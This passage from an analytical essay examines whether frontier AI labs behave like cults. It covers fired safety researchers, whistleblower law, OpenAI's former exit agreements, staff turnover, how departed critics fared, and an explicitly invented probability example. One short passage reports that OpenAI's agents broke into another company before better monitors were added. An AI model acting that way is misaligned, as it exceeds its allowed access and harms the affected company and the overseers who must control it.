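- The documents Balesni shared, and his messages with the executives who he says supported him.
- The email system's logs, which should show when Wang asked to lose her access, how many of the executive's messages she opened, and how soon she reported it.
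- The date the investigation began. An inquiry that started before the posts of September 10 and 11 can't have been a response to them.
- OpenAI's treatment of other employees who broke the same rules but hadn't criticized the company. If they got warnings, the firings look like retaliation.

The last would be the most useful, and only OpenAI has it. The company could show all of this to an independent investigator, or to the committee that received the letter, without publishing any secrets.

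### Two earlier disputes at OpenAI

Wang wrote that she and her colleagues "were not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". The best-known earlier case is that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in April 2024. He had worked on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people.

Aschenbrenner gave his account in a podcast interview that June. He had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its technology. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to board members, and the company reprimanded him for it. It later fired him for leaking. The supposed leak was a document of ideas about safety and security that he had sent to outside researchers for comment about six months earlier. He said he had removed anything sensitive and that sharing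 such drafts was normal.

He said that before the firing, interviewers asked him at length about his views on security, his activity during Altman's removal and his team's "loyalty" to the company. In *OpenAI #8*, a sympathetic newsletter post, Thezvi relays the employee's claim that the interviewers told him at the end that he would have received only a warning if not for the security memo. If that is accurate, OpenAI punished him more severely for taking a concern to its own directors. OpenAI later said that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

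Aschenbrenner is the only source for the remark. His worry about security looks reasonable now that federal prosecutors have charged an OpenAI engineer with planting a recorder in a conference room, but he could have been right about spies and still have broken the rules. His case closely resembles Balesni's. Both men shared edited documents with outside researchers, believing they had removed the sensitive parts, and OpenAI apparently disagreed both times. An employer with vague rules about what counts as sensitive can enforce them against whomever it likes, even if it didn't write them for that purpose.

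In February 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive, whom Tech Brew (2026) names as Ryan Beiermeister, after she opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said she had sexually discriminated against a male coworker, an accusation she called "absolutely false" (KFGO, *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*), and no public evidence shows who is right.

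The same week, OpenAI dissolved the seven-person team it had set up in 2024 to keep AGI development true to the company's founding mission. This is poor evidence that OpenAI punishes internal critics, because the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, said that its research was wrapping up, and he stayed on as chief futurist.

OpenAI has thousands of employees and presumably fires some of them every month. Reporters write about the ones who had criticized the company because those firings are more newsworthy, so the public record would show a series of fired critics even if critics were no more likely than anyone else to lose their jobs. Fired employees also have a motive to say they were fired for their principles.

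Still, OpenAI gets a partial score for punished dissent. Aschenbrenner, Korbak, Balesni and Wang have each said under their own names that they were fired for raising concerns or working with outsiders on safety. Helen Toner, a former director, has said employees were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate. The score falls short of "strong" because no document or disinterested witness confirms that dissent was the reason for any of the firings, and hundreds of employees who criticized the industry's pace were not among those fired.

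### Google DeepMind and xAI

The closest parallel at Google occurred in its own research division, not at DeepMind, which was then a separate part of the company with its own leaders. In December 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, lost her job in a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. She said Google fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later, Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, who had defended Gebru. Google accused Mitchell of moving confidential documents out of the company. As at OpenAI, a critic left over an alleged breach of the rules on information, and outsiders couldn't see the evidence.

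Two episodes at DeepMind were milder. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team there, signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024 under his own name and kept his job. In May of that year, nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed an internal letter asking Google to end its contracts with military organizations. Time magazine reported in August that they had received no meaningful response. Nanda is well known in his field, and the letter he signed was about the industry in general, so his experience is weak evidence of how DeepMind would treat an ordinary employee who criticized it. DeepMind's score is "unknown".

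Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer at xAI, said in February 2025 that the company had told him to delete a post on X or lose his job. In the post, he had ranked AI models by how well he thought they wrote code and placed xAI's forthcoming Grok 3 below several OpenAI models. By his account, xAI objected that he had confirmed the model's existence, though Musk had already talked about it publicly. De Kraker refused to delete the post and resigned.

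Losing a job is a severe penalty for giving an opinion about a product, especially at a company whose owner also owns X and calls himself a defender of free speech. But De Kraker's dissent was very minor, and a company can reasonably ask its engineers not to advertise a competitor's product. xAI barely scores "partial", based on one named employee's account of one incident.

### Why researchers can speak

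Top AI researchers can criticize their employers mainly because they are hard to replace. The labs need specialized people to build better models, and Curi reports that competition for them in 2025 drove some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Some researchers also negotiated favorable vesting schedules, which determine when an employee owns the shares she was promised. A researcher who already owns most of her shares and could quickly get a job at a rival lab has little to fear from angering her boss.

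This bargaining power also affects what leaders say. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives at AI companies have to prioritize safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. If so, a lab that openly punished safety concerns would find it harder to recruit, even if its leaders privately found the concerns tiresome.

Employees' freedom to disagree may therefore depend more on the job market than on the labs' culture. A lab that suppresses dissent could lose researchers to a richer competitor, a risk that cult leaders don't usually face. But that risk could shrink, because AI systems already do a growing share of the labs' research. If researchers become easier to replace, it will be clearer whether the labs allowed open argument because they valued it or only because they needed to keep their staff.

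Bargaining power also did not protect Korbak and Balesni, who were both experienced. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, and Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, which studies misbehavior in AI systems. OpenAI may have thought that safety researchers were easier to do without than the people who make models more capable, or that the violations were serious enough to accept the loss.

Recruiters, office managers and customer-support staff almost certainly have less freedom to disagree than researchers do, but there is hardly any direct evidence about them. They are easier to replace, and many probably joined after the share price had already risen, so they would have less money to fall back on. People who label data for the labs through outside contractors are probably worse off still. Reporters rarely ask a receptionist what she thinks of her company's strategy, and if a lab punished her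 for answering, the public might never find out. The scores for punished dissent therefore describe researchers much better than they describe everyone else.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, a 2025 law that took effect in January 2026, forbids frontier AI developers to retaliate against certain employees who report dangers. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it would protect many safety researchers but probably not staff in unrelated roles. Other California law protects employees in general when they report illegal conduct.

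An employee covered by SB 53 can report a concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over her or can investigate and fix the problem. She must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who reported monthly updates on their response.

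METR and Redwood Research are not on the list of people an employee may report to. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, said California's protections in general cover disclosures to the government or inside the company, but not to private third parties or the press. He had no firm opinion on the OpenAI firings and thought the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups. Nolan (2026), who quotes Bullock in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that the three researchers likely wouldn't qualify as whistleblowers under the law.

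They might have a better case over what they said at work. If one of them told a manager about a danger serious enough to be covered by SB 53, and could show that the report contributed to the firing, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired that person anyway. None of the three has described their case that way, and they say they were doing their jobs.

Bullock's position is partly sensible, because anybody can found an AI safety group and a company can't let employees give its secrets to whichever one they trust. But the people best able to understand a warning about a frontier model often work for groups like METR, while a state attorney general's office may have nobody who can. The lab currently decides which outsiders hear about a problem. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let METR and Redwood in for six days, and critics complained that METR had too little time and access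 to investigate properly.

The labs also have their own policies on raising concerns. In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy, along with a hotline that takes anonymous reports. In the 2024 version of its safety policy, Anthropic promised to let staff report violations of that policy anonymously, protect them from retaliation, and let them go to the board if the complaint was about the official in charge. xAI's 2025 risk framework mentions protections for employees who warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. Google's general code of conduct forbids retaliation.

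Policies like these are weak evidence of how a company behaves, as Enron's long ethics code showed. Contracts can also undermine them. Whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. In August 2024, Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman about the complaint, worried that the agreements might be stifling legally protected reports to regulators (Grassley, 2024). An employee who believes her contract forbids a report probably won't make it, even if the company advertises a hotline.

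### Which dissent changed a decision?

Leaders may tolerate dissent because it does them no harm. Employees who can post their fears on X may feel that they have done something, and the company looks open-minded without changing what it does. If so, the labs' tolerance is less impressive than it seems. If employees' objections led to decisions that leaders didn't want, that would be evidence that dissent has real influence.

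Brockman's canceled donation and OpenAI's softer line on state regulation are the clearest examples. But sources close to the labs told Curi that executives had also adapted to a public backlash against AI, and that once regulation looked inevitable, they tried to shape the rules in their favor. Employees probably made the change easier and quicker, but they probably could not have forced it alone.

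The record is worse on safety testing, which these employees care about most. The House Democrats' letter cites a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast to ship the models on time. On the day the Democrats sent their letter, OpenAI announced that its new monitors had raised the alarm more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the breach.

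OpenAI improved its monitoring only after its agents had broken into another company. Dismissing the warnings was a serious mistake, but managers under deadline pressure also make it in hospitals, banks and space agencies. It isn't known whether anyone punished the two employees. If nobody did, this is a case of managers hearing criticism and rejecting it.

The petition's effect is harder to judge. According to Constantin, OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models by late October, and Anthropic delayed its next big training run in November. Both steps are close to what people who want to pace frontier development would ask for, and both required the companies to give something up. But by then the labs were also dealing with several hacking incidents, a Federal Trade Commission investigation and, in OpenAI's case, a subpoena from California's attorney general.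 Anthropic also announced in September, the month Coxon resigned, that it would let outside evaluators verify its safety practices. His resignation may have prompted that decision, or the company may have already planned it.

DeepMind's employees got the least of what they asked for. In May 2024, nearly 200 of them asked Google to drop its military contracts. Nine months later, in February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a promise not to build AI for weapons. A much larger protest had worked in 2018, when thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google chose not to renew that contract.

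Dissent at the labs has changed decisions, but mostly when many researchers objected together and outside pressure pushed the same way. Employees who raised unwelcome warnings alone have had much less success. That is a bad way to run a company that builds dangerous technology, but many employers that aren't considered cults have the same failing.

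## How hard is it to leave a lab and criticize it?

An employee whose warnings have no effect can still quit and repeat them in public, but she may lose money, freedom to speak, reputation, friends or her sense of who she is. How much she would lose affects how outsiders should interpret almost everything else about a lab. For example, her staying is some evidence that she believes in the lab if she could easily leave, but very little if leaving would ruin her.

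Leaving any good job means giving something up, so only three losses count toward a lab's score: losing pay or shares the employee has already earned, owing the company money, and giving up the right to criticize it.

### Where people go

The best-known figures on turnover come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm whose database tracks 650 million professionals. The firm promotes the database in the same report, so it has a reason to publish striking numbers. Its retention figures are also getting old. They measure how many people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still at the same company two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

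Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, describes newer figures from Zeki Data, a British data company. Zeki used public information compiled in August 2026 to analyze 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. It left out managers and nontechnical staff, and it may have missed people who don't advertise where they work.

| Company | Recruits still there after two years (SignalFire) | Engineers hired for each one lost, 2025 (SignalFire) | Researchers and advanced engineers hired for each one lost (Zeki) |
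|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.7 | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.2 (all of Google) | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.2 | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 2.1 | 3 (2025) |

The two hiring ratios for Anthropic differ a lot. OODA Loop, which reports the lower set of ratios, says they cover engineers in general, while Zeki counted a narrower group of specialists.

A high ratio of hires to departures can also come from fast growth, even if people quit at a normal rate. Suppose two labs each start the year with 100 researchers and lose ten of them, a departure rate of 10%. One doubles to 200 researchers, so it hires 110 people and its ratio is 11 to 1. The other stays the same size, so it hires ten and its ratio is 1 to 1.

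Anthropic's lead is partly due to its faster growth. Zeki found that research and engineering staff grew about 152 percent a year at Anthropic, 97 percent at OpenAI and 27 percent at DeepMind. If those rates held in the periods the ratios cover, the number of people who left in a year equaled roughly 7 percent of starting staff at Anthropic, 21 percent at OpenAI and 27 percent at DeepMind. The DeepMind estimate is probably too high, because DeepMind's growth has likely slowed. Anthropic still loses the smallest share of its staff, but by a much smaller margin than 22 to 2.

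Many of those who leave go straight to a competitor. Fortune (2025) reported SignalFire data showing that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and almost 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. Zeki found that a quarter of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Demis Hassabis, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June, and within a day of that Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Gemini, left for OpenAI.

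Others start their own labs. David Silver spent nearly 13 years at DeepMind before founding Ineffable Intelligence, which investors now value at $5.1 billion. In August 2026, Google's longtime chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three colleagues to start a company called Discovery Loop.

xAI has had the most dramatic departures. Musk started the company with 11 co-founders. Six had left by mid-February 2026, and the rest had reportedly gone by the end of March. Some may have been forced out, since Musk said in February that a reorganization had required parting with some people. One of the 11, Ross Nordeen, has since joined Anthropic, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). The loss of all the co-founders within three years seems more consistent with a difficult boss than with a devoted following.

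Labs also rehire people who left, which groups that treat leavers as traitors don't usually do. Lilian Weng left OpenAI and helped found Thinking Machines Lab, a startup led by Mira Murati. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), Weng quit the startup in July, saying the role was taking a toll on her health, and within days The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI. She was the fourth co-founder to leave the startup in a year. Another co-founder went back to OpenAI in January amid reports that the startup had fired him for "unethical reasons". Fortune (2026) quoted a message about those allegations: "We do not share these concerns."

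This mobility is mostly among elite researchers and mostly within one small industry. A person who moves from DeepMind to Anthropic can keep her beliefs about AGI, her professional friends and probably her income. The turnover figures therefore show that it is easy to leave a particular lab, but they are much weaker evidence of how hard it is to leave the field or turn against it.

### Why high retention is hard to interpret

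The retention figures don't show whether people stay at a lab because they are devoted to it, because their shares are rising in value, or because the work is interesting. DeepMind, which hardly anyone calls a cult, kept 78 percent of its recruits, almost the same proportion as Anthropic.

Shares alone could give Anthropic employees a strong reason to stay, even if they had no interest in the mission. Technology companies typically grant shares that vest over four years, and people who quit give up whatever hasn't vested. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion in the spring of 2023 and $61.5 billion in March 2025. On a typical schedule, someone who joined in the spring of 2023 and quit in March 2025 would have given up half her shares just after the company's value had risen about fifteenfold.

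When Meta was recruiting heavily in 2025, Amodei refused to match its offers because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented colleagues. Employees who turned Meta down gave up guaranteed money but kept their Anthropic shares, which turned out to be an excellent investment, so loyalty may not be the only reason they stayed. Axios reports that the chance to own stock before a listing was drawing researchers to Anthropic and OpenAI.

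Researchers also told Axios that they care about computing power, a say in what gets built, and the freedom to pursue their own technical approach. Nolan's sources at DeepMind gave similar reasons for departures there. One former engineer said that those who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". If dull work is one reason people leave DeepMind, some researchers probably stay at Anthropic because the work interests them.

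High retention isn't typical of groups that people call cults. The sociologist Eileen Barker studied the Unification Church for her 1984 book *The Making of a Moonie* and found that around 90 percent of people who attended one of its workshops never joined, and that most of those who did join left of their own accord within two years. Anthropic kept 80 percent of its recruits for that long. The comparison mainly shows that retention is a poor measure of control. Anthropic's higher figure doesn't mean it has a stronger hold on people than the church did, and high turnover at xAI or OpenAI doesn't rule out control there.

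For most of the period covered by OpenAI's 67 percent figure, the company had much harsher terms for departing employees than is normal, and people left anyway.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, leaving OpenAI was fairly easy, but criticizing it afterward could be financially ruinous. The company paid employees partly in units that entitled them to a share of future profits. Once the units vested, employees reasonably considered them theirs.

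On May 17, 2024, the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper wrote, in a passage Willison reproduces, that OpenAI's exit agreement barred people who left from ever criticizing the company, or even admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all of their vested equity, which Piper described as "likely worth millions of dollars".

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, had refused the terms. He quit in April because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He said the equity he expected to lose made up 85 percent of his family's net worth. His refusal helped make the terms public. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the leaders of the superalignment team, left in the week of Piper's article, and their departures also helped because people wondered why former employees said so little about their reasons for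 leaving.

Altman apologized the next day in a statement that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes in full. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the provision should not have been in any document, that he hadn't known about it, and that this was one of the few times he had been truly embarrassed running the company.

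Piper then obtained the documents, which senior executives had signed. Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the holding company that had the power to cancel the equity. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took this as a sign that he did know. It isn't proof, because chief executives sign a lot of papers they haven't read, but if he didn't know, he looks careless at best. In two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI gave the departing employee seven days to sign a long and complicated set of documents, which is very little time to find a lawyer and decide whether to risk most of one's savings.

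Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier. If so, the company knew about the problem before Piper's story appeared but reversed itself only afterward. Within a week of the story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units and released them from the ban on criticism, except where the company had also promised not to criticize them.

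OpenAI also controlled when people could sell their units. The units didn't trade on any exchange, so employees could cash them in only through sales the company organized, and OpenAI could exclude former employees or let them sell less than current ones. Being shut out of those sales is almost as bad as losing the units. In June 2024, after press reports about this, OpenAI said former employees could sell as much as current ones.

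Altman's point that OpenAI never took anyone's equity is a weak defense, because the threat could keep people quiet without being carried out. The agreements also mean that former employees' silence or praise before 2024 is almost no evidence that they were content, since they may have been protecting their equity.

This is the clearest case at any lab of the kind of exit cost that raises a score. Documents confirm it, and OpenAI applied it to departing employees as policy for about five years. OpenAI would have scored "strong" in 2023, but now scores "partial" because it has dropped the policy.

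### The regulator and the "Right to Warn" letter

The agreements also led to the whistleblower complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator. According to AP (2024), a July 1 letter on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers urged the agency's chair to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from going to regulators. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024) reports that OpenAI allegedly made employees waive federal rights, including the right to a reward for reporting violations. The whistleblowers also alleged that employees needed the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities.

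If OpenAI did require employees to get permission before talking to federal authorities, that is worse than the ban on public criticism. A company can argue that former employees shouldn't disparage it publicly, but it has no good reason to vet what they tell the government. Grassley asked Altman how many employees had requested such permission since 2023, and whether the company had granted it. OpenAI said that its policies protected employees' right to make these disclosures. The complainants were anonymous, and there is less public evidence for these claims than for the ones about equity.

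In between, on June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter. They asked the labs for four commitments:

- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested money
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization
- to support a culture in which current and former employees can criticize the company openly
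- not to retaliate against people who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The last is the most demanding, and no company would accept it easily, since the employee decides when the other channels have failed. Constantin reports that in October 2026 House Democrats asked Altman for a milder version, a promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

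Two of the signatories who had already left OpenAI withheld their names, even though the company had by then said it would release former staff from the ban on criticism. They may have distrusted the promise, worried about future employers, or wanted to avoid attention. A change in the contract evidently didn't remove every deterrent to speaking openly.

Grassley later introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would give employees who report AI dangers federal protection that a contract couldn't take away. Grassley's office lists the Government Accountability Project and Encode AI among the bill's supporters.

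### Terms at the other labs

Anthropic also had agreements that stopped people from criticizing it. In the summer of 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that he knew from private information that the company had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to say anything bad about it or reveal the promise. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied on the forum within days that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the US, and that it had begun removing them on June 1.

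McCandlish said Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity. That matters because severance pay is usually extra money, and a person who refuses it keeps everything she has already earned. Non-disparagement clauses are also very common in severance agreements. The secrecy was less defensible. McCandlish admitted that some agreements hadn't made it clear that people could say they had signed one. He said anyone who had signed was now free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

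Anthropic began removing its non-disparagement terms two weeks after Vox's first story about OpenAI, so that scandal probably prompted the change. In October 2024 it committed in its safety policy not to let any non-disparagement clause stop anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing the clause. Anthropic also scores "partial" on exit cost, but only barely, because departing employees never risked losing what they had earned. The score is based on a co-founder's admission. A lab that had kept quiet about similar terms would have scored "unknown", which is a flaw in the scoring method.

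Google DeepMind restricts where people can work next more than what they can say. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had put some British staff under non-compete clauses, which barred some people working on Gemini from joining a competitor for six months and some senior researchers for as long as a year. DeepMind kept paying them during that time. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind employees regularly contacted him in despair about how to escape these terms. Google said it used non-competes selectively and that its contracts followed market standards.

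AI changes so fast that a DeepMind researcher who sits out a year under a non-compete, even on full pay, may come back with outdated skills. The clauses could also keep people at DeepMind who would rather leave, and may have contributed to its 78 percent retention. California courts refuse to enforce almost all non-competes, so the other labs' San Francisco employees are much freer to join a competitor. In late 2025 the British government consulted on limiting or banning non-competes. It is unclear whether DeepMind has since shortened its own.

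DeepMind scores "weak" on exit cost because its clauses neither take away money employees have earned nor forbid criticism, and they haven't stopped a steady flow of researchers to Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Banks and hedge funds in London use similar clauses.

xAI's exit cost is "unknown". Its co-founders have found other work without obvious trouble, but co-founders have money and lawyers, and little is public about the terms for ordinary employees. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer whom it accused of copying trade secrets before taking a job at OpenAI. Companies outside the AI industry bring such cases too. Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 of its former employees now work, over claims that the company extracted confidential information from job candidates.

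### What became of the critics

The best-known critics have mostly done well. Kokotajlo kept his equity after OpenAI's reversal. He founded a forecasting nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, and in 2025 was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might escape human control. US Vice President JD Vance said he had read it. Few junior policy researchers reach readers that senior, and Kokotajlo might never have done so if he had signed OpenAI's agreement and kept quiet.

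He also kept criticizing the company. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reports his estimate that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024. The estimate is rough because he was a critic counting his own former colleagues, but many of them did leave publicly.

Steven Adler left OpenAI in late 2024 and said publicly in January 2025 that he found the pace of AI development "pretty terrifying". He has since written a newsletter and a critical essay for The New York Times, and co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. His new job depends on AI companies caring what he thinks, but he was still willing to give Nolan one of the harshest on-the-record quotations about Anthropic.

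Other critics moved to a rival or made money. When Jan Leike left OpenAI, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and he joined Anthropic the same month. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, started an investment fund that was managing more than $1.5 billion the following year.

David Robinson's case is too recent to judge. He led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and says he also led the writing of the safety reports released with its major launches. He resigned at the start of October 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays his argument that OpenAI finds problems by trial and error, which guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures are getting bigger as the systems get more capable. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power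 plants, with layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

Robinson wrote that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". He sounds more like someone who disagrees with his former employer than someone who escaped from it. OpenAI's reply was also mild. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a spokesperson listed ways the company was tightening security and working with outside testers. A week later, Robinson repeated his criticism in an NPR interview, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026). He clearly isn't afraid to talk, but his next job will be better evidence of whether talking hurt his career.

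Robinson had been at OpenAI for three and a half years, which he said made him one of its longest-serving employees. By that point, people have usually vested a lot of equity, so he could probably afford to resign on principle.

Public resignations have become fairly common. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people who quit OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI with public farewells in one week of February. One of them, the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, left Anthropic with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril".

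These examples probably overrepresent critics who did well, because a critic who founds an institute is more likely to make the news than one who can't find work or takes a dull job in another industry. Safety researchers also have unusually good options after leaving, since foundations and wealthy donors fund research groups outside the labs that value experience inside one. An engineer who criticized a lab's treatment of its contractors would have fewer places to go.

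Legal action can also discourage criticism. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, the safety advocate, said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI for his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI said it was trying to find out whether Musk, who was suing the company, was behind Calvin's organization. Even if that was the purpose, former employees who learn that their messages to an advocate could end up with OpenAI's lawyers have a reason to stop writing them.

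### Why stay anonymous?

Former Anthropic employees spoke anonymously to The Washington Post in November 2026 "to avoid retaliation from the company", according to Slashdot. Their fear is hard to reconcile with what happened to the critics who used their names. Anthropic can't fire people who have left, and McCandlish said criticizing it had never put their vested equity at risk.

Former Anthropic employees who talked to a reporter could still have had something to lose. Some may have broken confidentiality agreements by doing so, which would give Anthropic grounds to sue. Others may have wanted to work there again, or at one of the many companies that depend on it. They may also have had friends at Anthropic who would suffer for the association. Newspapers tend to describe all these worries as fear of "retaliation", so the word may mean anything from a lawsuit to an awkward reference.

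Vendrov and Shaya Zarkesh criticized the company under their own names that autumn. But Vendrov waited more than three years and left out anything he thought his confidentiality agreements covered, writing that he hoped other people would fill in the rest. The anonymous sources are good evidence that some former employees are afraid of Anthropic but weak evidence that it has retaliated against them, though a single documented case would change that assessment.

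### Friends, identity and life afterward

People who leave cults often say that the hardest part is losing their friends and their sense of purpose. These losses are harder to examine than contracts. For her 1988 book *Becoming an Ex*, the sociologist Helen Rose Fuchs Ebaugh, a former nun, interviewed 185 people who had left a role central to their lives, including nuns, doctors and divorced people. She found that they typically had doubts, looked for alternatives and reached a turning point, then had to build an identity as someone who had left that role.

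Vendrov's suppressed doubts fit the early part of this pattern. At 2 a.m. one night, unable to sleep, he messaged a stranger who had criticized Claude's personality on Twitter, and the stranger put him in touch with a friend. After a phone call with the friend, Vendrov considered reporting the conversation to Anthropic's security team, then went over it and decided he hadn't revealed anything confidential. Tourish and colleagues would recognize this as self-policing. But a conscientious employee of any secretive company would do the same after a strange phone call, especially at a company where an FBI agent had warned the staff about foreign spies.

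Ebaugh's pattern applies to divorce and to leaving medicine, so finding it at an AI lab doesn't make the lab a cult. It suggests that some employees have invested as much of their identity in the job as people do in a marriage or a religious order, which makes leaving painful even when nobody has done anything to make it so. Sharma planned to study poetry after leaving Anthropic, a large change of identity for a machine-learning researcher.

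There is less evidence about friendships. The colleagues who endorsed Coxon's concerns after he quit Anthropic were not shunning him, and Zarkesh addressed the letter to "my former colleagues" as people worth persuading. In some religious groups, the most harmful practice is that leaders tell members to cut off anyone who leaves. That would be very hard to maintain in an industry where the person who left may be your boss again next year. Someone who says the labs shouldn't exist may still get far fewer dinner invitations, but nobody has collected evidence on that.

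Research on people who leave controversial groups also gives reason to use their testimony carefully. For *Leaving Cults* (1987), the sociologist Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had voluntarily left three controversial religious groups. About two-thirds said the experience had made them wiser, and fewer than one in ten felt that the group had duped or brainwashed them. Other researchers found that former members who had been in contact with anti-cult organizations described their groups much more harshly than those who had not. People who leave a lab and then work among its critics may likewise describe it more harshly than those who leave quietly.

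The labs' critics benefit from their past affiliation in a way that most people who leave cults do not. Former sect members often hide their past from employers and new friends. But articles almost always identify Adler and Kokotajlo as former OpenAI researchers, which is a large part of why people listen to them.

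## What evidence would settle the question?

Most of what outsiders know about life inside the labs comes from people who chose to talk, and they probably differ from colleagues who didn't. Nolan, for example, relied on five informants to describe how growth has strained Anthropic's culture. Even if all five are right, their accounts can't show how many of the company's employees feel free to disagree.

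### Why more articles won't help much

Former and current employees who talk about the labs have opposing motives. Some former employees have grievances, and a few now earn their living by criticizing the labs. Current employees have shares to protect. If d'Ancona's estimate of their holdings is right, a scandal that lowered Anthropic's share price by 1 percent would cost the average employee around half a million dollars on paper. We can't assume these biases cancel out, because nobody knows how strong each one is.

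Readers can't tell whether three articles that quote unnamed employees rely on three people or on one. Reporters also have an incentive to write the more dramatic story. "Cult" makes a better headline than "demanding employer", and a journalist who spent a month at a lab and found an ordinary office would have trouble selling an article about it.

Coverage of the four labs is also uneven. Google DeepMind and xAI each score "unknown" on four of the six rows, while OpenAI and Anthropic have no unknowns. If reporters looked into OpenAI ten times as often as xAI, they would find more bad incidents at OpenAI even if the two companies treated their staff identically.

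### How much should each fact count?

A base rate is how common a feature is among comparable organizations. A likelihood ratio is how many times as likely a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Evidence with a ratio near 1 does little to show whether the claim is true, even if it sounds striking.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 ambitious technology start-ups are cult-like, so a randomly chosen one has a 2 percent chance of being cult-like. All the numbers in this example, including those in the table, are invented.

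| Evidence about a company | Cult-like companies with it (of 20) | Other companies with it (of 980) | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a company with it is cult-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has a grand mission | 19 | 784 | 1.2 | 2.4% |
| One anonymous person alleges punished dissent | 18 | 490 | 1.8 | 3.5% |
| Records show that managers systematically punish doubters | 16 | 49 | 16 | 25% |
| Named employees criticize the company and keep their jobs | 2 | 588 | 0.17 | 0.3% |

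Of the cult-like companies, 95 percent have a grand mission, but so do 80 percent of the others. Dividing 95 by 80 gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Only 19 of the 803 companies with a grand mission are cult-like, so learning that a company has one raises the chance that it is cult-like from 2 percent to 2.4 percent.

Systematic punishment of doubters is far more informative because few ordinary companies do it. In this example, it occurs at 80 percent of cult-like companies and 5 percent of others, a ratio of 16, which raises the chance that a company is cult-like to 25 percent. Most companies that punish doubters are still not cult-like, because ordinary companies far outnumber cult-like ones. If 10 percent of start-ups were cult-like instead of 2 percent, the same evidence would raise the chance to 64 percent.

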